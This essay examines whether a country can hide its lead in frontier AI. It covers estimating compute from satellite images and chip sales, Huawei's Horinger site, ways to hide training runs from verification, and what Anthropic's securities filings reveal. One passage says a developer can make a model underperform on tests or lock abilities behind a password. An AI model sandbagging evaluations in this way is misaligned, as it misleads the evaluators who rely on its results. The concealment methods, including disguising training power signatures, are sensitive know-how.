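# Can a National Lead in Frontier AI Be Kept Secret?

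## What a lead consists of and what hiding it would mean

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI system that is among the most capable at a given time. Current examples include OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, which write text and software, interpret images and carry out long tasks with little supervision. The companies that train such models are called frontier labs, and the strongest of them are American. Developers elsewhere, above all in China, are some months behind. A lead here means the time a rival would need to match what the leader can do today, usually measured in months. A government in the leading country may want to hide how far ahead its labs are, or how they got there.

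### How a lab makes a frontier model

A frontier AI model is a neural network, made of many layers of simple connected units that pass numbers to one another. Each connection has a strength, called a weight, and training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs become useful. The trained model is stored as a large file of numbers, and anyone with that file and enough chips can run it.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence written for governments, building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Staff first collect and clean huge amounts of text, images and other data, much of it from the internet. The network then learns broad knowledge from billions or trillions of examples, a stage called pre-training. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The industry uses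 "compute" to mean both the chips and the calculations they perform, and measures training runs in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks such figures, estimates that GPT-4's training in 2023 took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP and, much less confidently, that xAI's Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26 in 2025.

Post-training needs fewer chips and more people. Engineers show the model good examples from a particular field, or reward good answers and penalise bad ones (reinforcement learning), alternating training with tests until they are satisfied with the results. Since the start of 2025, a growing share of the gains has come from post-training and from letting models compute for longer before they answer. After post-training, the lab adds web access, filters for harmful content and other software, and releases the model. Most leading American labs sell access over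 the internet and keep the weights on servers they control. Some developers, including most of the prominent Chinese ones, publish open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

Release comes late in this process. Delaney and Acharya (2025) note in *The Hidden AI Frontier* that the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each spent months inside their companies before the public could use them. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it already had another model that had performed at gold-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad problems, which it did not plan to release for months.

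In the United States, private companies do all this. Industry produced more than 90% of the notable frontier models of 2025, according to Fudan University's commentary on the 2026 AI Index, Stanford's yearly survey of the field. Caixin Global (2026), reporting on the same survey, puts private American investment in AI at $285.9 billion. A government that wanted secrecy would be asking it of firms whose ordinary business involves sharing information. Outside investors want to know what they are paying for, customers need to use the models, and the research staff come from many countries and change employers.

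### The parts of a lead

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research institute RAND, traces modern AI capability largely to three inputs: compute, data and algorithms. It uses "algorithmic insight" to mean, roughly, knowledge of a method that gives more capability from the same compute. Training turns the inputs into weights, and weights running on chips produce capability. The three inputs, the weights and the capability are the five components of a lead. For most of them, learning about the component gives a rival something quite different from obtaining it.

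| Component | What a rival gains by knowing of it | What a rival gains by possessing it |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | A ceiling on the size of the leader's next training runs | The means to train and run models of that size |
| Algorithms | Evidence that a better method exists, and a hint of where to look | More capability from its own compute, over several generations of models |
| Data | Which sources and filters repay the effort | Collection and labelling work saved, though it still has to train |
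| Weights | The model's size, and so roughly what it costs to run | A finished model to use and adapt at once, plus some clues to the method |
| Capability | How far behind it is, and that the result is attainable | The work the model does, and outputs on which to train its own model |

"Possessing" a capability means being able to use the model, which requires only a paid account. A rival with an account can attempt distillation, training its own model on the other model's outputs so that it gains some of the same abilities. For algorithms the two columns are nearly the same, since someone who knows the whole recipe has it. Participants in the RAND workshop thought that some of the most important insights could leak through an overheard phone call. Stolen weights need only chips, but a stolen recipe still needs compute, data and engineers before it produces anything.

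How much each component contributes to a lead is disputed. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) examined how far the scores of 809 language models on a broad academic exam depended on training compute, release date (a proxy for shared methods) and developer. The models were released between October 2022 and March 2025. At the frontier, compute accounted for 80–90% of performance. The compute behind the top model grew about 5,000-fold over the period, while shared methods contributed a 7.5-fold gain. Proprietary techniques mattered much more for small, cheap models than at the frontier.

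If that is right, a rival with perfect knowledge of the leader's methods but far fewer chips would still trail. But Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his essay series Situational Awareness (2024) that methods had looked unimportant only because the labs used to publish them, and that once publication stopped, secret methods could be as useful as having 10 to 100 times as much compute. The regression doesn't settle this. It gives each company one fixed efficiency advantage for the whole period, so a breakthrough that a lab made halfway through may end up in the unexplained remainder, which accounts for 32% to 47% of the variation, depending on the sample. The data also stop in March 2025, early in the shift towards post-training. The compute finding is solid for the years it covers but may overstate compute's share today.

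### Four things a secret can cover

A government or a lab could try to hide any of four things. The most basic is the *existence* of an effort to build frontier AI. The *level* is how capable the resulting models are. The *method* is how the lab made them, including its algorithms and choice of data. The *artefact* is the model weights.

In practice, a project can hide some of these and reveal others. The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb during the Second World War, hid its existence as well as its methods. Frontier labs cannot hide that they exist, though they can hide a particular model or project. They advertise their level because high test scores attract customers, but they withhold the method and the artefact. They have also come to disclose less. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much developers disclose,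 fell from 58 to 40 in the figures that Fudan University cites. By contrast, the developer of an open-weight model releases the artefact, which gives others a good view of its level, but may still keep the training data secret.

A country's level of AI capability is partly hidden by default, because a released model shows only the minimum the country has reached. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, list the obstacles the United States would face in measuring Chinese models. A developer can deliberately make a model underperform on tests or lock some of its abilities behind a password, and no known test establishes the most that a model can do. All of these would be equally useful to an American government that wanted to mislead China.

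A leak about one of the four can also help a rival catch up on another. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, a historical study, recounts that the United States published an official account of the bomb project, the Smyth Report, five days after the attack on Hiroshima. General Leslie Groves, who directed the project, had concentrated on guarding the most technical details. His critics objected that even a general outline would save a rival time, and the historian Michael Gordin thinks they were more right than wrong, because Soviet engineers used the report as a checklist of problems to solve. The Soviets also had spies to fill in the gaps, so nobody can say how much time the outline alone saved. Still, the episode suggests that engineers can learn which problems have solutions from news of a rival's level, even though that news transfers no technique.

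### How long a secret lasts

Keeping a method secret postpones the day a rival catches up, but it does not make the lead permanent, because the rival keeps working. The value of the secret is the length of that delay.

Measuring a lead in months also makes different kinds of advantage comparable. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite estimates that better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given result about threefold a year, while the compute used in frontier training runs has grown about fivefold a year. Together, these trends raise what researchers call effective compute about fifteenfold a year. A rival improving at that pace is about ten months behind if it has a tenth of the leader's effective compute, and about five months behind if it has a third.

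Evaluators usually measure the gap by finding the older American model that a new Chinese one matches and counting the months since its release. This way, CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, found a gap of about eight months in spring 2026, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that it may have reached nine. A lead, however, is defined as the time the rival still needs to catch up. The two numbers agree only if the rival goes on improving as fast as the leader did, and neither accounts for models that a lab has not released. The measured gap also depends on the comparison chosen. As the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, models appear in jumps, so comparing the laggard with the next frontier model above it, the next one below it, or a smooth line through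 them all gives different answers.

For a secret method the arithmetic is short. Count in months from the day the leader has the method working, and let:

- D be the time until the rival has a working version through its own research;
- T be the time until the method leaks or a spy steals it;
- C be the time the rival then needs to put the stolen knowledge to use.

The secret protects the leader for whichever is shorter, D or T + C.

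Suppose the leader is eight months ahead and the rival would need eight months to find the method unaided, so D = 8. The method leaks after two months (T = 2) and takes three months to copy (C = 3), so secrecy protects the lead for T + C = 5 months. Perfect security would have protected it for eight months, the most that any level of security could achieve, so the leak shortened the lead by three months. If copying took seven months instead, the stolen version would be ready after nine months, one month later than the rival's own, and the theft would have gained the rival nothing.

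Setting D equal to the whole lead is a simplification. Part of a lead may be chips, and a rival short of chips might discover a given method long before it closes the overall gap. A secret can also lose its value early if something better replaces it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count both independent discovery and replacement under an insight's "shelf life", which they think ranges from weeks to years depending on the innovation.

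C varies even more. It is close to zero for weights if the thief has the chips to run them, so protecting a lead in weights depends almost entirely on preventing theft. The thief gets only the model it took, though, and Delaney and Acharya note that a rival must steal a model the lab is still using internally to catch up, because a released one is already months old. For methods, C depends on the thief's compute and engineers, and on how much of the knowledge can be written down. Soviet spies took about 10,000 pages on the atomic bomb, but a senior researcher's sense of which experiments are worth running is harder to put on paper, and a rival who lacks it will copy more slowly.

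### Two starting positions

Aschenbrenner thinks AI labs could keep their secrets if they were guarded like weapons programmes. He described lab security in 2024 as that of an ordinary start-up, with thousands of people able to see the most important methods, but he estimated that only dozens at a given lab need the details of any one breakthrough. A lab could vet those people, isolate them and monitor them closely. Quantitative trading firms already keep secrets that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation. Their main adversary is not usually a foreign intelligence service, though, and he thinks labs could withstand one only with government help. In his view, keeping the secrets would mean a lead of one or two years rather than one or two months.

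The opposite position is that nobody can close a commercial, international science. The physicist Niels Bohr made an early version of this argument in 1939, when colleagues proposed to stop publishing on nuclear fission and he insisted that physics must never admit secrecy. Bohr objected on principle, while the present-day argument is more practical. The ideas that matter are often short, many people and documents hold them, the people who know them move between firms and countries, and the product is on sale. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues supply much of the evidence for this view but don't hold it themselves. They consider the problem tractable, though the strongest protection would restrict how researchers travel and talk, and might need the state's help.

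Aschenbrenner is betting that security measures can make T + C longer than D. His opponents think T will be short regardless of security, and that D would be short even if nobody stole anything.

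## Compute: what buildings, power and chip sales show from outside

Compute is the hardest of the five components of a lead to hide, because the chips need land, electricity and cooling on a scale that satellites can photograph. A rival can use a series of estimates to put an upper limit on the size of a country's next training runs, but each estimate makes that limit less precise.

### From a satellite image to a training run

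The most detailed public account of the chain is Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how its analysts keep an open database of large AI data centers. They hear of most sites from news reports, company announcements, permits and social media, and find others by accident. While looking for a Meta site in an Ohio business park, they found Amazon and Microsoft sites there too. In the images, they tell a data center from a warehouse or factory by its combination of cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation.

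Cooling equipment reveals the most, because almost all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat, and the equipment that removes it usually stands on the roof or beside the building. The analysts used the specifications of hundreds of products to work out how a cooling unit's type, floor area and fans relate to the heat it can remove. At a Google building in Omaha, for example, they counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW). The water flow given in a permit converts to almost exactly the same figure.

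From there the analysts, or anyone copying them, can go on as follows:

1. Dividing the cooling capacity by a small overhead gives the IT power, meaning the power available to the computers themselves.
2. Dividing the IT power by what one chip draws, together with its share of the server and network around it, gives the number of chips. The analysts seldom know the type of chip. They infer it from the site's owner and from what that company was buying about three months before the building opened.
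3. Chips differ in speed, so the analysts convert the count into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power. One H100 peaks at 1.979 × 10^15 operations per second on 8-bit numbers and at half that on the more precise 16-bit numbers. Epoch believes most frontier training now uses 8-bit numbers.
4. Multiplying the combined peak speed by the length of a run, and by the share of peak speed that a run achieves in practice (its utilisation), gives the run's size in FLOP. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 H100-equivalents could complete about 6 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, slightly more than the estimate for Grok 4.

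Epoch expects its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value in 80% of cases. The worst errors come from misidentifying equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the analysts at first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts (GW), far too much for a building of that size.

The chip count is less certain than the power estimate because it is based on that estimate and also requires a guess about the hardware. The researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that images were of limited use for this reason. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* acknowledges that satellites cannot see chips indoors, but argues that the images provide an independent check on companies, since images of sites in the United Arab Emirates and Tennessee did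 not match the official announcements.

A government would probably obscure little by sealing the permits and telling companies to stop talking about their sites. Epoch had six sources on power capacity for OpenAI's data center in Abilene, Texas, and their figures ranged only from 139 to 190 MW per building. Losing two or three of those sources would widen the margin of error but wouldn't hide the site, and the spending that companies report to investors would still provide a check.

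Construction also gives a rival early notice. Among the sites in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), the time from breaking ground to a full gigawatt ranged from 1 to 3.6 years. Anyone buying images could therefore see capacity for larger American training runs being built well before those runs began. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

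### Huawei's site at Horinger

American data centers are easy to study from outside because their permits are public and their owners discuss them openly. The campus that Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips, has built at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is harder to study. Cottier and Bye (2026) used commercial images and public documents to examine it in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*.

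The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. The roofs in the north zone have few or no cooling towers, so those buildings are unlikely to hold powerful AI chips, which give off more than ten times as much heat as ordinary servers in the same space. That left four buildings with dense cooling equipment and a combined IT capacity of 286 MW. To tell whether they were running, Cottier and Bye looked for water vapour above the towers and for the coloured ghost images that turning fan blades produce. Three of the four showed signs of running.

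Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), the database entry for the site, puts the IT power in use at 170 MW. This is below 286 MW because the fourth building is idle and only about 76% of the racks in the area are reportedly occupied. Combined with estimates of Huawei's chip sales, the power figure suggests about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, together equal to 81,000 H100s (90% confidence interval 36,000 to 141,000). If the whole site worked on a single training run for 90 days at 40% utilisation, with 8-bit numbers, it could complete about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly the estimate for Grok 4. Across the confidence interval, that maximum ranges from about 2 × 10^26 to 9 × 10^26 FLOP.

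So even in a country that does not want to be watched, the method gives estimates accurate to within a factor of two or so, which is enough to compare sites that differ greatly in capacity. Cottier and Bye estimate that Horinger has 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world, and no plausible error in the chip count would account for a fourteenfold difference.

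Some of the evidence came from Chinese sources. A local government announced that the fourth building had passed a completion filing in September 2026, which helped Epoch estimate that it would open in December. *Inside China's 'unlikely' AI computing hub* (闫, 2026), an article for the state news agency Xinhua, reported that Inner Mongolia's computing capacity had reached 363,000 petaflops by August. Local officials who want investment have reasons to advertise, even if the central government would prefer that they didn't. Plans also leak. TechNode (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, meant to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a site it was still building.

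### How much outsiders can find

A few well-studied sites are not enough to estimate a country's total compute. In November 2025 Epoch's database covered 13 American sites with about 15% of the world's AI compute. By September 2026 it covered 86 sites and 44%, and on December 3 the estimate was 46%, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. Globaïa's *The Build-out*, an online chart of Epoch's data, shows only three of the 86 sites in China and attributes this to what open sources can verify. Public data is therefore much better for American compute than for Chinese. Intelligence agencies have better satellites and other sources, so a government can find at least as much as these figures show.

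Chip sales offer a way to count compute without locating it. The supply chain is narrow, with TSMC making nearly all the advanced processors and three firms making the high-bandwidth memory that goes with them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses Epoch's estimates of who owns the chips. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, Epoch had traced 15.7 million to the company that owned them. Another 1.12 million were attributed only to China, and 3.36 million belonged to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of this remainder and leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for, which they take as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

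The bound is weaker than it looks, because someone can know that Microsoft owns a chip without knowing which building it is in. The bound also treats chips with known owners as accounted for. That is reasonable if the chips being sought belong to an unknown buyer, but not if a government has asked a known owner to cooperate. The US government could use the 15.7 million chips with known owners as well as the missing million.

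Country totals are estimates as well. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes a database that uses customs and production records to estimate where chips are. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives a public estimate of Chinese compute, partly in case the American government has no credible secret one.

A site's cooling mostly determines how small it must be to go unnoticed. Koopmanschap and Barten compared facilities of different sizes with the ordinary buildings around them.

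| Chips (H100-equivalents) | Power | Cooling equipment | Chance of finding it by satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on so small a building | Good, unless the owner hides it deliberately |
| 1,000 | about 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers of the kind found on hospitals and hotels | Poor |
| 100 | about 0.1 MW | Ordinary outdoor units; the whole facility fits in a 12-metre container | Close to none |

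The 10 MW threshold is based only on results from an image classifier built by the researcher Joshua Clymer. It detected every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that four misses are weak evidence for a threshold. A determined agency might also detect smaller sites than the classifier did.

It might also do worse against an unfamiliar design. Epoch notes that the standard Amazon data center can hold tens of thousands of chips but has no obvious fans outside. Its analysts recognise these buildings because they have seen others like them, so a government could make a site harder to recognise by using a new design. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out that deliberate concealment could hide sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the larger size would be difficult.

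### The size of site that a large run needs

Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, asks how much equipment someone would have to hide to complete a run of 10^27 FLOP, about twice the estimate for Grok 4, within two years. The answer is about 20,000 H100s drawing 32 MW, including cooling. The sum divides the size of the run by what one chip can do in 740 days:

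10^27 ÷ (1.979 × 10^15 operations per second × 40% × 6.39 × 10^7 seconds) ≈ 19,800 chips

This estimate already assumes a realistic utilisation of 40%, but it generously uses the chip's speed for 8-bit numbers. A developer that trained with 16-bit numbers at the same utilisation would need about 40,000 chips and 63 MW. Both power estimates are well above the 10 MW threshold. Parshall takes that threshold from Koopmanschap and Barten, so the two papers do not independently confirm it.

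The two-year length of the run matters more than the number format. Parshall assumes a treaty has slowed everyone down. In an open race, a run that starts later with better chips and methods overtakes one that takes too long. At current rates of progress, Parshall puts the longest run worth starting at about four and a half months. Fitting 10^27 FLOP into that time takes about 107,000 H100s and 170 MW, or twice as much of both with 16-bit numbers. The most efficient liquid-cooled chips would cut the power by around 40%. Even so, a government hiding a competitive run of this size would have to hide more computing power than now operates at Horinger. The frontier may need much more. In late 2025, Epoch projected that the largest run two years later could use 2.5 million H100-equivalents.

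### Ways to hide the chips

Most research on hidden compute is about how inspectors could enforce an international agreement. It assumes that countries declare their data centers, that officials may visit suspicious buildings, or that someone can read the electricity meters. A rival spying from abroad has none of these advantages, only satellites and whatever its agents and hackers can obtain, so it could miss hidden compute that the research suggests inspectors would find.

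According to Parshall's work on the electricity grid, a cluster of just 16 H100s draws about 26 kilowatts around the clock, as much as 20 American households, and utilities have found loads of that size before. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year at some 4,000 sites, which Parshall estimates drew 20 to 40 kilowatts each. The utility compared readings at different points of its network to locate the sites and cut the theft by more than 80%. But that utility owned the meters, and if a government were hiding a training run from a foreign rival, the domestic utility would be on the government's side.

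A developer could hide a training run by splitting it across several sites. In ordinary training, all the chips exchange updates after every step, which is why developers put them in one place. In distributed training, each cluster trains its own copy of the model for many steps before sharing updates. Parshall estimates that the two-year run would need 10 to 12 clusters of 2,048 chips. Each cluster would draw 3.3 MW, making it too small for satellites to find reliably. Matching the pace of an open race would take more than 50 clusters.

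The clusters may not need new buildings. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that many existing data centers have enough power for a cluster of 5,000 chips, and recommend tracking the chips instead of the buildings.

Simulations suggest that splitting the run adds little computing as long as the clusters are large and well connected, although nobody knows the overhead at frontier scale. The clearer drawback is that every site needs electricians, network providers and technicians, any of whom could talk. With clusters of 16 chips, the two-year run would need over 1,200 sites. A few dozen medium-sized sites look like the best compromise, and they would probably stay hidden from a rival that has only satellites. Counting chips would not reveal them either, since 107,000 chips are about a tenth of the number that Koopmanschap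 and Barten expect to remain unaccounted for.

Another way to hide a cluster is to put the chips inside a large industrial plant. Parshall assumes that an extra load will stand out unless the host uses at least five times as much power. About fifty industrial sites in the United States, including refineries, steel mills and chip factories, are large enough to hide a 32 MW cluster. A 170 MW cluster would need a host that draws about 850 MW, and there can't be many of those. But a spy without meter readings cannot apply the five-to-one test, and the cluster's cooling equipment would sit among the plant's own. Any new construction would still show, and so would the orders behind it. Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest watching the suppliers of data center components, whose public statements or documents could reveal a customer.

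Putting a data centre underwater is the most exotic option and the most carefully studied. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, considered 100,000 H100-equivalents in 75 to 100 sealed capsules on the seabed. Submarine cables already carry far more than the 150 to 200 MW required, so power would not be an obstacle. Cooling would be easier than on land, and at a depth of 35 metres even a gentle current would spread the heat too thinly for a satellite to detect. An underwater microphone could detect the hum of the transformers, but only within about 5 to 20 kilometres, which generally means inside the other country's territorial waters.

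Large training runs break down often. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. If failures grow in proportion to the number of chips, 100,000 chips would produce one every half hour. Many repairs consist of reseating or cleaning a connector by hand, which nobody can do inside a sealed capsule, so the operator would have to install a lot of spare equipment and accept long delays. Laying the cables would also be conspicuous, because perhaps 20 to 30 ships in the world can do it and outsiders can track most of them.

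Teague and colleagues think a mine or an ordinary-looking industrial building would be easier. Technicians could walk in, deliveries would look routine, and the owner of an underground site could pass the digging off as mining. They give no cost for either, so the comparison is a judgement. Both would have to release their heat, which limits how well they can be hidden. Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, note that large sites have distinctive thermal signatures. They also think it unlikely that any large data center today gets its power through buried lines, which would be another sign to look for.

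### Hiding the use of a known site

All these schemes involve hiding the chips. A government that only wants to hide a particular training run can do so more easily by running it in a data center that everyone already knows about. Colossus 2 has about 14 times the capacity of Horinger, so a run of 10^27 FLOP would occupy roughly a seventh of it for 90 days without changing how the site looks from above.

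A power meter at the site might detect a training run. During training, the chips alternate about once a second between calculating, which takes a lot of power, and exchanging updates, which takes less. Answering users' requests doesn't produce this regular cycle. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) adapts a sonar method for tracking a tone as it drifts. In simulations, the method recognised at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

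They then tried eight ways of disguising the rhythm. The detection method defeated nearly all of them, including random pauses between steps. Varying the amount of calculation in each step to an extreme degree worked better. The best version hid 73% of the five-minute windows, but the irregular steps made the model learn less efficiently, and a small test model needed 93% more computing to reach the same quality. Over a full day, the detection method still caught 87% of such runs. Another version needed 267% more computing, and the method caught every run within six hours.

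Disguise may be more practical than these results suggest. The power readings came from a model of a data center, not a real one, and the researchers measured the learning penalty on an AI model thousands of times smaller than a frontier system. They also name a countermeasure they did not test, which is to put batteries between the chips and the meter. The batteries could charge and discharge in time with the training and leave a flat signal. This would cost money and waste some energy, but it would not slow the run. The method also needs a tamper-proof meter on the site that takes at least two readings a second, and no government would allow a rival to install one outside a treaty.

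So a rival can learn from the outside that a large computing effort exists and roughly how large its training runs could be, but usually not what the chips are doing. It also may not know who is using them. Epoch AI estimates that VNET Bayin Ulanqab, a Chinese site, has 123,000 H100-equivalents, but its *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) lists ByteDance only as a possible owner and user. American labs rent much of their compute from cloud companies under contracts that are often secret. The reports on DeepSeek's planned site said its 160,000 chips were for serving users, not training, but that information came from people familiar with the plan and could not have come from a photograph. Epoch AI also estimates that these sites use on average 60–80% of the power they could draw, so not all the capacity is in use.

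The results of training are harder to judge from outside. At 81,000 H100-equivalents, Horinger is a little smaller than the world's leading data centers were in mid-2024, so China looks about two years behind by the size of its biggest sites. American evaluators who compared the models themselves found a gap of eight or nine months. The two measures can differ because developers can train across several sites and make up for missing chips with better methods or distillation. A rival who judged a lead by the size of data centers could therefore be wrong by more than a year.

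How useful the ceiling is therefore depends on how much secret methods matter, which is disputed. If compute still dominates at the frontier, as Mertens and colleagues found, a decent count of chips reveals much of a country's capability. But if Aschenbrenner is right about the value of hidden methods, a rival could count every chip correctly and still badly underestimate what the country can do with them.

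## Money: what investors and securities law bring into the open

A frontier lab has to raise tens of billions of dollars from outsiders, so financial documents often show who is renting a data center and for how long. Satellite images seldom show either. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the middle of 2026, according to *AI*, a technology newsletter issue (Parekh, 2026).

### Private investors and lenders

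A private company has to disclose very little to the public. Its large investors usually negotiate information rights in their contracts, which entitle them to regular accounts and often to forecasts. They have to keep this information confidential, but every fund that invests adds people who know it.

Augment, a marketplace for private shares, describes a leak of this kind in *Anthropic's S-1*, a compilation of public reports. Anthropic told investors that its revenue was $4.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and it reportedly forecast $10.9 billion for the second. The Wall Street Journal obtained the figures. The official numbers, released in October, were about $4.7 billion and $11.6 billion, so newspaper readers had known the lab's revenue to within a few per cent for months.

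A company that borrows to build a data center has to convince lenders that the rent will repay the loan, so it tells them who the tenant is, how long the lease lasts and how much capacity the data center will have. If it sells bonds, rating agencies and many more funds see the terms. A lab that rents its compute has little control over these disclosures, since the landlord does the borrowing.

Labs themselves may also need more outside money. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, reports that Anthropic's capital spending was only $482 million in the first half of 2026. But Anthropic has begun in some cases to buy chips and equip data centers itself, and equipment makes up around 80% of a data center's cost.

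### Anthropic's registration statement

Before a company can sell shares to the American public, it must file a registration statement, usually on Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market. It can begin with a confidential draft, as Anthropic (2026) announced it had done on June 1. But according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, the company must publish the statement and every earlier draft at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors.

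Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) became public on October 26. According to its cover page, a company organised by the co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to shareholders. Buyers of the ordinary shares get little say in how Anthropic is run, but they receive the same disclosures as shareholders elsewhere. Parekh, Tully and Kahn (2026) report the main figures in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

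| Subject | What Anthropic disclosed | What a rival learns |
|---|---|---|
| Compute commitments | About $800 billion by Parekh's count, including $161 billion for Google chips leased through Broadcom and $115 billion with Google Cloud | Who will supply the lab, with what hardware and on what scale |
| Research spending | $9.7 billion on computing for research and development in six months, according to Kahn | A ceiling on recent training |
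| Revenue | $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, 14 times the figure a year earlier | How much growth the lab can pay for itself |
| Customers | 11,900 businesses each worth over $100,000 a year, up from 950 in September 2025, according to Tully | How widely companies use the released models |
| Risks | 94 pages, covering among other things slower growth, falling prices and customers who can leave at short notice | Where the business is vulnerable |

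The compute commitments were the filing's biggest addition to public knowledge. Before the filing, the investment firm InterCapital could document only a little over $145 billion of them, and it had no price for the Google and Broadcom deal. Readers of the filing disagree about the new total because they count different agreements. Tully counts seven contracts worth $630 billion, 70% of it non-cancellable, while Kahn arrives at as much as $750 billion. Both totals are more than four times what InterCapital had found. Some of this information had already come out in the preceding weeks, in leaked drafts and a presentation to investors.

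The research figure is the nearest thing in the filing to a measure of training. A rival could convert it into FLOP by assuming a price for computing, say $2 for an hour's use of an H100:

- $9.7 billion pays for 4.85 billion hours, or about 1.1 million H100s running day and night for half a year.
- At 40% utilisation and with 8-bit numbers, those chips would complete about 1.4 × 10^28 FLOP, nearly 30 times the estimate for Grok 4.

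This covers everything Anthropic's researchers did in six months, including small experiments and failed runs, so the largest single run must have been smaller, probably much smaller. A price of $4 would halve the result. The research spending figure might also be too high by about a fifth. Kahn gives another $2.4 billion for serving customers, which brings the total to $12.1 billion, but Tully's quarterly figures allow at most about $10.3 billion of compute costs.

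Even a rough split between research and customer service is valuable, because outsiders had struggled to estimate it. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, had used compute data to infer a gross margin of about 44% for the second quarter, implying that serving customers cost about 56% of revenue. On Kahn's figures, it cost about 15% of revenue over the half-year. The two may define costs differently, but if they don't, a rival relying on PitchBook's estimate would have badly underestimated how much compute was going into new models.

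Form S-1 requires a company to describe its business, finances, main contracts and risks. It does not require a training recipe, a list of data sources or the test scores of an unreleased model, but the filing can still reveal strategy. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets Anthropic's core plan as "closing the loop", which means using AI to build better AI, and says the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. A foreign government can learn from this that Anthropic considers automated research decisive, but not how far the work has progressed.

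The risk pages are weaker evidence. Companies write them partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and Mowshowitz found that most of the text in such filings is repetitive boilerplate. He also thinks that Anthropic played down both the dangers of AI and its own willingness to pay for safety, to sound like a normal company. A rival who took these pages as a candid assessment of the technology could be misled.

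Revenue roughly indicates how a company's released models compare with competitors'. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter, after more than doubling in the second. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown partly to a period when Anthropic's models had become less competitive in practical quality, though seasonal demand may also have contributed. A rival could compare the models more accurately by testing them.

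OpenAI has not gone as far. It announced on June 8, 2026 that it had submitted a confidential draft of its own. It made the announcement because it expected the news to leak, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Confidential IPO Filing Joins Race for Largest Public Listing Ever* (2026). It had not decided when to list, Wehner (2026) reported in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*. In August its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that the company would list in 2027, or sooner if growth held up, according to Dina's *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (2026). Until OpenAI publishes its draft, outsiders have to piece together its finances from leaks, its own announcements and its partners' accounts.

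### Reports after the listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, in an offering that raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Since then, section 13(a) of the Securities Exchange Act, reproduced in the Federal Reserve's *Periodical and Other Reports*, has required the company to keep its disclosures up to date. A listed company publishes a full report every year and a shorter one every quarter. It must also report certain events on Form 8-K, usually within four business days, including the signing of a major contract outside the ordinary course of business.

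A research breakthrough is not on that list, and American law imposes no general duty to announce everything investors would like to know. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that pure silence does not violate the main rule against misleading investors, although a half-truth can. So a lab may say nothing about an unreleased model far ahead of its competitors' models, but it may not tell investors that competitors have caught up when it knows they haven't.

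A lab can often help a government hide a lead by legally keeping quiet. But if the government wants the lab to understate its capabilities to deceive a rival, executives would risk committing securities fraud.

### What partners disclose

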